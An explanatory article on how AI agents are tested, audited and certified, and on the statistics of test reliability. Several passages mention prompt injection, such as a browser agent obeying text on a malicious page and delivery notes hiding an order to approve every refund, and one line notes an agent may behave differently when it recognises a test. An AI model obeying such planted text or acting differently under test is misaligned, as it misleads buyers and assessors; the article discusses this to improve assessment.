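# Trust in AI agents and the trustworthiness of the assessments behind it

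## How AI agents are assessed and by whom

An AI agent is an AI model given tools and instructions so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The model, usually a large language model, produces text, and the tools turn some of that text into actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a bill. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and process insurance claims. Few of the people who depend on the results examine the agent themselves, so they rely on an assessment, which is any organised examination of the agent, its model or the company behind it that produces a finding others may use. The assessor, the person or body conducting the examination, may work for the company that built the agent or come from outside it.

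There is no agreed definition that separates an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer, and handle vague requests and new tasks. ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio all met these criteria.

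### Why outsiders can seldom check an agent

Unlike a kettle, an AI agent doesn't reveal most of what matters about it in a single use. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the US policy non-profit Fathom, attributes this to agents' non-determinism, opacity and autonomy.

Non-determinism means that the same request can lead to different results on different runs, so one successful trial is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails one time in twenty will still pass five trials in a row about 77 per cent of the time. Agents are also opaque. An auditor can read the code of ordinary software, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can simply read as rules. Often the vendor, the company selling the agent, has no access to those numbers either, because it rents the model from another company. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly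 all of the 30 agents they studied ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

Autonomy also makes agents harder to assess, because they act in sequences where an early error can spoil later steps and anything they read along the way can steer them. In 2025, security researchers showed that Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, which security specialists call prompt injection. To rule this out, a tester would have to anticipate the malicious text. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that outside auditors can often only test an agent's components one at a time and infer from the combined results that the whole agent is probably safe.

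An assessment can start to mislead within days or weeks because the system it covers can change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often update their systems without having outside assessors re-examine them, and that when servers are overloaded, providers sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone.

Users and regulators have even less information than buyers. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Regulators relying on public information would have found nothing for 135 of the survey's 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

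### One agent, from the vendor's tests to the buyer's decision

In an invented case, a small vendor sells an agent that handles returns for online shops. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either issues a refund of up to £100 or passes the matter to a person. The vendor wrote the instructions and connected the tools, but the model comes from a large developer (a company that trains models). A furniture retailer is thinking of buying the agent.

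The vendor's engineers test the agent first. They write 400 imaginary complaints, each with a correct outcome, and a program checks after every run whether the right sum went to the right customer. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded is called the grader. The agent gets 372 right, so the vendor's sales staff tell shops that it resolves 93 per cent of returns correctly. The vendor may be reporting the figure honestly, but it wrote the questions itself and nobody else has seen the evidence.

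An evaluation is any assessment by testing, and a benchmark is only one part of it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing company Humane Intelligence, drew this distinction for Fathom. Whoever runs an evaluation also has to define its scope, choose methods, and analyse and report the results. Our vendor pays an outside evaluator to do this. The evaluator writes 50 hostile cases, some with delivery notes that contain a hidden order to approve every refund, and runs each case ten times. In six of the 50 cases, the agent pays out wrongly at least once. The evaluator reports this to the vendor, and to the public only if the contract allows. Its evidence comes from testing whichever version was live that fortnight, through the same interface a customer would use.

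The next kind of assessment is an audit, which examines claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that is often not public. The criteria have to exist before the auditor starts, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification. Here the vendor claims that a person reviews every refund above £100 and that staff repeat the tests before each update. The auditor reads logs, interviews staff and compares release dates with test records, and finds that two of the last nine updates went live untested. The auditor writes a full report for the vendor's directors and a summary for its customers. How confident readers can be in such a report depends on the auditor's access, time and methods, so Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels.

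The vendor repairs its release procedure and applies for certification. A certification body reviews the test results and audit findings and decides whether the agent meets a published standard, such as AIUC-1, which was written for AI agents. If the agent meets the standard, the body issues a formal statement that it does, intended for any reader. The statement applies to a defined scope, such as version 4 of the agent with the £100 limit, and the certifier can later suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC caution that the statement does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. If the vendor instead issued the statement on its own authority, the ISO/IEC term would be a declaration, commonly called self-certification.

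An accreditation body examines the certifier and makes no finding about the returns agent. It formally states to those who depend on certificates that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

The retailer's purchasing manager now has a certificate, a two-page summary of the audit and the 93 per cent figure, but has probably never heard of the six hostile cases. The retailer also wants a refund limit of £300, because it sells expensive items such as sofas, and the certificate does not cover that. So its staff test the agent on 200 old complaints from their own files before they sign. The retailer's customers see none of this. They rely on the retailer, which relied on a certifier that used some records kept by the vendor.

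### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. The vendor's benchmark was first-party, the retailer's trial on old complaints was second-party, and the certifier acted as a third party.

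Some cases are less obvious. Even an outside consultant does first-party work if the vendor hires and controls them. Consumer organisations and regulators who enforce consumer protection law count as second parties. People in the industry do not always use the terms as the standard defines them. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, speaking to Fathom, called audit firms and certification bodies the second party, although they normally are not under the ISO/IEC definitions.

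An evaluator that the vendor pays but does not control can still count as a third party. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and treat impartiality, which they explain as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest, as a separate matter. A third-party evaluator can therefore still have reasons to please the vendor.

First-party assessment has some advantages over assessment by outsiders. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said that companies assessing themselves had better access to the relevant material and, at the time, more mature methods. It also passed on a warning from industry that companies forced to publish their internal assessments might examine themselves less thoroughly. But it judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since companies may be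 more forgiving of their own systems than outsiders would be.

### The assessors in 2026

Developers' own teams test models while building them and before release, and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. A small group of outside specialists, most of them non-profits, also evaluates models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses what frontier models can do and what risks follow. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for looking inside models. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and had announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months,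 compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Governments run their own institutes to assess AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Both have tested models before release, and developers fixed some of the problems the institutes found.

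Commercial firms make up the rest. Some come from accounting, consulting and cybersecurity. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Desai, who wrote *Schellman CEO* (2026), heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Others are start-ups, such as Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026.

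Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on what is counted. Brundage and colleagues estimated, from figures gathered around the end of 2025, that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. In autumn 2026, Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A UK government market study used a much broader scope, including every supplier of assurance goods and services, and estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK alone, 84 of them specialists. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the sector added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and third-party firms were a relatively small part of the sector.

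The smaller figures are the relevant ones for estimating how many outsiders can examine a leading developer in depth, and they are probably already too low. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up to agree on common standards, grew from eight members in December 2025 to twelve by November 2026, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Demand has also risen since six large companies pledged in the White House Accord of September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

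### Model, agent and company

Most specialist evaluators examine models and the few companies that train them. Most people, however, encounter AI through the banks, social media platforms and news organisations that deploy it, as Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This matters because a finding about a model, an agent built on it or the company behind either one does not automatically apply to the others.

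HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues studied, shows why. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers use Breeze to set up their own agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Even if OpenAI's tests show that a model nearly always ignores malicious instructions, those tests did not include HubSpot's templates, the customer's database or the permissions the customer chose. A customer can set a Breeze agent to start automatically whenever certain data change and to work in the background without human approval. Whether that agent would overwrite the wrong records depends on the whole setup and cannot be determined by testing the model alone. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers cannot inspect the model.

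Other evidence concerns the company. HubSpot lists compliance with SOC 2, a framework under which an accountant reports on a company's controls over its customers' data. An agent could still quote wrong prices even if those controls were excellent. HubSpot also had the security firm PacketLabs try to break into the product, but published neither the method nor the results, so an outsider cannot tell which parts the test covered. Nor does a Breeze agent's misbehavior show that its underlying model is bad, since the fault may lie in a template and the same model may do well in another product.

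Brundage and colleagues call this mistake, judging a whole system by one of its parts, an abstraction error. They want auditors to examine the entire company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, partly because a model can do harm inside the company that developed it even if it is never released. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes similar advice from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that wants audits to cover incentives inside AI companies. But even a thorough audit of OpenAI would not cover the settings that a HubSpot customer chose. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy other people's models from their proposal, but they note that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An agent's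 buyer therefore needs evidence about both the underlying model and the company deploying it.

Evidence about an agent itself is harder to produce than evidence about its underlying model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that expanding a test from a model to a system to several agents working together adds sources of variation to the result. Vendors also publish less evidence about agents. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they studied and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards specific to the agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who rely only on documents about the model risk false assurance.

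## Why an agent's credibility depends on its assessment

The furniture retailer that is thinking of buying a returns agent has to decide how far to rely on a product it cannot inspect. A short argument describes its position:

1. The retailer cannot observe how good the agent is.
2. It therefore has to go by a signal, such as a certificate or a test score.
3. A signal is informative only if bad agents are less likely to obtain it than good ones.
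4. So the retailer's confidence in the agent can be no better founded than its confidence that the assessment separates good agents from bad.

Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average quality falls. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that advertise their skills in online directories. The usual formats let a vendor list a skill but have no field for how often the agent performs it correctly. If one kind of listing attracted more trust, every bad vendor would copy it, since copying is free. Vendors then have no reason to pay for reliability, because buyers cannot see it.

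A credential can break this pattern if faking it would cost a bad vendor more than the vendor would gain by passing as good, and if it is cheap enough to be worth getting for good vendors. Mittal derives this from a mathematical model and illustrates it with a simulation that uses invented reliability figures, so the result shows how such a market could work but doesn't measure how real ones do.

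### Trust and trustworthiness

An assessment can make people trust an agent without giving them good reason to. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which public debate tends to confuse. One party gives or refuses trust, and judging the other party's trustworthiness means looking for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Competence and reliability apply easily to an AI agent, while honesty and motivation apply more naturally to its vendor.

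Opinion polls measure only trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. Those figures do little to help a patient decide whether to trust a particular doctor. A product's popularity isn't evidence that it is sound, either. O'Neill says that 50,000 biscuit buyers "jolly well can" be wrong. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, which is hard because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

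On this view, audits matter because they give people indirect evidence of performance they cannot judge themselves. Audits can also give those being audited a reason to behave better, even when the public learns nothing from the audit. If the returns vendor fixes its release procedure after a confidential audit, the agent becomes more trustworthy, but shops have no new reason to trust it. In a later essay, *A Point of View*, O'Neill adds that systems of accountability make trust easier only if people have reason to trust those systems too.

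### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 70 per cent of returns agents on the market are sound and that an assessor passes 95 per cent of the sound ones. How confident should a buyer be in an agent that has passed? That depends on a number the buyer seldom sees, the share of unsound agents that also pass. Call it *u*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

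$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.70\times 0.95}{0.70\times 0.95+0.30\times u}$$

Out of 1,000 agents, 700 are sound, and 665 of those pass. The remaining 300 are unsound.

| Share of unsound agents that pass | Unsound agents with a pass | Chance that an agent with a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 50% | 150 | 82% |
| 95% | 285 | 70% |

In the bottom row, sound and unsound agents pass equally often, so the certificate is worthless and the buyer is as confident as before. The buyer can still have fair confidence in a certified agent, because 70 per cent of certified agents are sound, as in the whole market. But that confidence comes from knowing the market, and somebody had to find out how many of its agents were sound.

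Buyers rarely know how strict an assessor is. Suppose the retailer thinks the assessor is equally likely to be strict, passing 10 per cent of unsound agents, or lax, passing 95 per cent. A pass then raises its confidence in the agent to 81 per cent. That is slightly below the midpoint between 96 per cent, its confidence if it knew the assessor was strict, and 70 per cent, its confidence if it knew the assessor was lax. It is below the midpoint because lax assessors pass more agents, so a pass also raises the chance that the assessor is lax, from 50 to 58 per cent.

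The retailer's doubt about the assessor makes it less sure of the agent. To be 90 per cent confident in the agent, the retailer has to be about 83 per cent sure that the assessor is strict. Even if it were certain of that, this certificate could not raise its confidence in the agent above 96 per cent.

In this example, a strict assessor refuses about 30 per cent of agents and a lax one 5 per cent, so a published refusal rate would help the retailer judge how strict an assessor is. The rate alone would not show that the assessments are reliable, because an assessor can refuse many agents and still refuse the wrong ones.

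### Other grounds for trust

Even after using the agent for a year, a retailer can rely on its own experience instead of a certificate only for faults it would have noticed. Customers are less likely to complain about a refund that is too large than about one that never arrives. Rare errors also take a long time to appear, and the vendor may have changed the underlying model in the meantime.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn from experience in a market that contains bad AI systems. They paid 330 people to make 30 judgements each about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. In every round, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the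 group.

Participants who saw no quality labels learned after every round whether the answer had been correct, but their estimates of how many of the ten systems were bad did not improve significantly. They guessed too high when three were bad and too low when six or nine were. But the experimenters replaced all ten systems after every round, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it. A retailer that keeps a single, unchanged agent is in a better position.

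Reputation pools the experience of many users, which helps with rare errors, but only if bad agents get worse reviews. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 150,000 ratings in ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. Almost anyone can rate an agent there, but the accounts that control it cannot. On each of the three blockchains they studied, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid for the agent or used it. One extra top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100, and it cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than a third of a cent on Base.

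Xiong and colleagues also traced reviewers' accounts to their first source of money, and flagged those with a common source as probable fakes under common control. The flagged accounts made up between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Once their ratings were removed, 87 per cent of rated agents on Base had no ratings left, compared with 16 per cent on Ethereum. Shared funding is only indirect evidence of fraud, and the designers of ERC-8004 had warned against relying on an unfiltered average. Still, a buyer who relied on one would have learned very little about the agents. Honest ratings can also mislead, because an agent can build up a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out.

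A warranty avoids the problem in a different way, because the seller risks its own money. O'Neill counts a shop's offer to take back unwanted goods, no questions asked, as useful evidence of quality. If the returns vendor promises to reimburse every wrong refund, the promise costs more to a vendor whose agent makes many mistakes, so such vendors are less likely to offer it. The retailer can work this out without an assessor.

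Someone still has to assess afterwards whether a particular refund was wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes requiring agents to deposit a bond before they take on high-consequence tasks, and to forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. How well the bond works as a safeguard then depends on how well the overseer judges. Warranties also cover only losses that money can repair, and only while the vendor can pay. A solid warranty gives a retailer good reason to expect compensation but less reason to expect a good agent, since the vendor may have put the cost of errors into the price.

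Buyers can also reduce how much trust they need by limiting what an agent can do. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites Hu and Rong's list of six grounds for trust between agents, one of which is this kind of constraint. A £100 cap on refunds limits the loss from any single mistake, whatever the agent's quality, provided someone has checked that the cap works.

All this weakens the argument if "assessment" means a formal certificate. A shop with a year of carefully checked refunds, a warranty and a low cap may have good reason to rely on an uncertified agent. The argument is much harder to reject if the shop's own checks and other users' ratings count as assessments, because they are also useful only if a bad agent would have done worse on them.

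### When certified websites were worse

Measuring how many bad products obtain a certificate is usually hard, because buyers who could identify the bad products would not need one. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) measured this for websites. Two organisations, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, awarded privacy seals that sites displayed to reassure visitors, often on registration and checkout pages. Edelman checked which of roughly half a million sites, the most popular according to a large US internet provider, held a seal.

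He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them automatically. SiteAdvisor's programs gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages each address received. They also installed the software a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 94.6 per cent were trustworthy by this measure, compared with 97.5 per cent of the sites without one. Certified sites were therefore more than twice as likely as uncertified sites to be untrustworthy. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. It also persisted among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways of failing an automatic test.

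Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Sites know more about their own conduct than the certifier does, and they decide whether to apply. If certification is easy to get, it attracts sites that need to look better than they are. The returns agents show how this can make certified agents less likely to be sound than uncertified ones. Suppose every unsound vendor applies to the lax assessor but only half of the sound vendors do, because the others already have good reputations. The assessor passes 285 unsound agents and about 332 sound ones. Only 54 per cent of certified agents are sound, compared with 96 per cent of uncertified ones. With the strict assessor and the same applicants, 92 per cent of certified agents would be sound.

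TRUSTe seems to have been lax. According to Edelman, it relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and one report found that it had revoked two seals in ten years. It also charged the sites it certified, an arrangement better known from the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and 284 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were trustworthy. Edelman treats this as a sign that stricter certification works, but the evidence is weak. With only three untrustworthy sites in the group, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, certified sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, though this difference was not significant either. BBBOnLine's process was also slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

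Edelman suggests that people still pay for a seal that marks worse sites because users learn slowly, so a certifier that starts with respectable members can benefit from their reputation for years. Old membership lists fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he had no record of how sites behaved in the past, so he judged them all by their later conduct.

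TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman circulated an early version. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. A 12 per cent refusal rate is compatible with adverse selection, because it doesn't show how many bad applicants got through. SiteAdvisor's errors would explain the gap only if they were more common for certified sites. TRUSTe had a stronger objection about one of the four bad sites Edelman had named, which had never held a seal and was on TRUSTe's customer list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

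The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015) later approved a settlement under which TRUSTe paid $200,000. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual re-checks it had promised. Most of that period came after Edelman collected his data, so the alleged lapses cannot explain his result, but they are another reason to doubt how carefully TRUSTe checked its members.

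### A sound agent with no certificate

Lack of certification may be a reason to doubt an agent, though it does not make the agent bad. How strong a reason it is depends on how many vendors apply. If all 1,000 returns agents go to the strict assessor, 305 fail, and 35 of those are sound, so an uncertified agent in that market has about an 11 per cent chance of being sound. If one vendor in five applies, and sound vendors are no more likely to apply than others, the chance is 66 per cent, slightly below the 70 per cent for the market as a whole.

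Economic theory predicts that if proving quality is free, the best sellers will do so first, then the next best, until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Erlei and colleagues note that this process is often incomplete in practice, because sellers disclose selectively or hide bad news in complicated documents. Proof also costs money, which a small vendor may not have.

Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 AI agents in their index: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex. A buyer who treated all the others as unsound would almost certainly reject some good ones. It makes more sense to treat an agent without such documentation as average and look for other evidence, such as a trial on the buyer's own cases.

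### A true certificate that readers take too far

TRUSTe's best defence was that its seal certified only that a site followed its published privacy policy and gave visitors notice and choice about the use of their data. The seal's rules did not restrict spyware or the volume of email. Edelman gave a fresh email address to one certified site, Maxmoolah, whose privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and received 485 messages a week. He deliberately chose SiteAdvisor's broader measure because, he argued, users took the seals as a general sign of good business practice. So TRUSTe could have been right about what its seal certified, and Edelman could also have been right that its members were worse in ways that mattered to users.

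An assessor may be strict about everything it tests, but an agent whose only fault is one it doesn't test for will pass as easily as a sound agent. If all unsound agents are of this kind, a buyer who was 70 per cent confident in an agent before seeing its certificate should be no more confident afterwards, even if the certificate is accurate.

Buyers of AI agents can easily mistake compliance with a standard for evidence that an agent is safe, because compliance documents are easier to find than safety results. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, but most of the 30 had no published safety results. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that two common standards leave gaps. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not how its agents behave, and SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents,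 such as prompt injection.

A narrow label can still be useful. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, some participants saw a truthful accuracy score for each system. All the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had learned from poor data and would fail in use. Seven of the eight high scorers were good when three systems in ten were bad, but only one of the four was good when nine were bad. People who saw the scores chose bad systems less often in every version of the market. They earned significantly more when three or six systems were bad, but not when nine were.

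Certifiers are partly responsible for how people read their labels, and TRUSTe sent mixed messages. Edelman reports that TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications. But its marketing to websites quoted a customer who said that the seal had "built confidence" among visitors and brought in more registrations.

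## How reliable and valid the tests are

The returns vendor bases its claim of 93 per cent on running each of 400 invented complaints once. Before relying on that figure, a shop would want to know whether repeating the test would give a similar result, and whether a pass means that the agent handled the return properly. Reliability is the degree to which an assessment gives the same result when repeated, and validity is the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid.

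### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time sounds dependable, but its chance of completing eight runs in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 43 per cent. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this for agents, pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. Programmers more often quote pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If the agent's chance of success on task *i* is *p*<sub>i</sub>, then averaging over all the tasks gives:

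$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\text{average of }p_i^{\,k}\qquad\text{pass@}k=\text{average of }1-(1-p_i)^k$$

τ-bench simulates customer service for shops and airlines. In 2024 even leading agents, such as one running on GPT-4o, solved fewer than half of its tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 per cent. Newer agents do better but still vary. On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in realistic software products, the model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6 per cent of tasks and all three times on 58.8 per cent. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 83.0 and 57.6 per cent.

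The 43 per cent figure assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. If it instead always handles nine out of ten kinds of return and always fails on the other, its average and its pass^8 are both 90 per cent. An agent that averages 90 per cent can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere between 43 and 90 per cent. Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8 per cent on E-Bench. If its chances were equal on every task, it would succeed three times in a row 40 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 58.8 per cent, which means that its failures cluster on particular tasks. A shop would probably prefer clustered failures, because it can learn which returns to send to a person.

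Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and asked the agents how confident they were. They then calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

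Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the customer service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

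An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. For outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails scores the maximum of 1. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, so the slow trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

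### How much of a score is luck

The vendor's 400 complaints are a sample of all those it might have written, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move with fresh questions. For a pass rate *p* on *n* unrelated tasks, the standard error is:

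$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.93\times 0.07}{400}}\approx 0.013$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 90.5 to 95.5 per cent. If the vendor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The margin of error of 2.5 percentage points is too optimistic if the tasks resemble one another. Suppose the vendor's engineers thought of 40 situations and worded each in ten ways, and the agent gets the same result on all ten versions. The 400 tasks then provide only as much evidence as 40, and the margin of error grows to about 8 percentage points. Anthropic found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

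Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. They ran each model ten times in every combination of two agent programs and two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs differed even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. This was partly because of rounding in the calculations and the way servers process requests in batches. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these small differences grew into different solutions.

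When a vendor announces a gain of two or three points after a single run, the gain may be due entirely to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 after one run, helped by a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After repeated runs, the lead fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Small gains take many runs to confirm. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Some benchmarks now require repeated trials. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the public ranking for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work,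 requires at least five per task.

Testing two agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models. At a correlation of 0.5, comparing the agents task by task reduces the margin of error on the difference by nearly 30 per cent without adding tasks.

### Three hundred runs without a failure

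Suppose an assessor watches the returns agent handle 300 complaints and sees no wrong refunds. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be before that record became implausible. If the agent failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. So the assessor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

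A retailer that handles 100,000 returns a year could have 1,000 wrong refunds and still be within that bound. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the agent has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a mistake, and the retailer should expect about 100 wrong refunds a year.

Testing alone is impractical for ruling out very rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues compare agents with industrial safety systems, whose strictest grade requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and with US aviation, where the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, an assessor would need 300,000 failure-free runs to support the industrial figure and three billion failure-free hours for the aviation one. Safety engineers in these fields also study how a system can fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of possible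 failures in a reactor.

The rule also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the agent's real work, but a fraudster chooses the message that works. Tests on 300 honest complaints provide almost no evidence of what the agent will do with a delivery note that contains a hidden order to approve the refund. Testing it on hostile messages would provide better evidence, but only about attacks like those the tester thought of. Even if the agent resists 99 per cent of independent attempts, someone who can try 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The bound also stops applying when the vendor changes the model, and it doesn't apply at all if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

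### The same model in different software

As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent measures the model together with the software around it, called a harness or scaffold. The harness passes instructions to the model, runs its tools and controls what information it receives next. Its effect on the score can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the tasks in one harness and 34.9 per cent in another, at the same temperature. Changing only the temperature raised the score of a different model, DeepSWE-preview, from 20.4 to 31.4 per cent.

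An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and whether it has to succeed once or every time. In one of the programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks at the first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once, but only 15.5 per cent every time. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. The highest is useful to a programmer who can run all five results and keep one that works. A shop that uses an agent to pay refunds gets only one attempt at each, so it should look at the lower figures.

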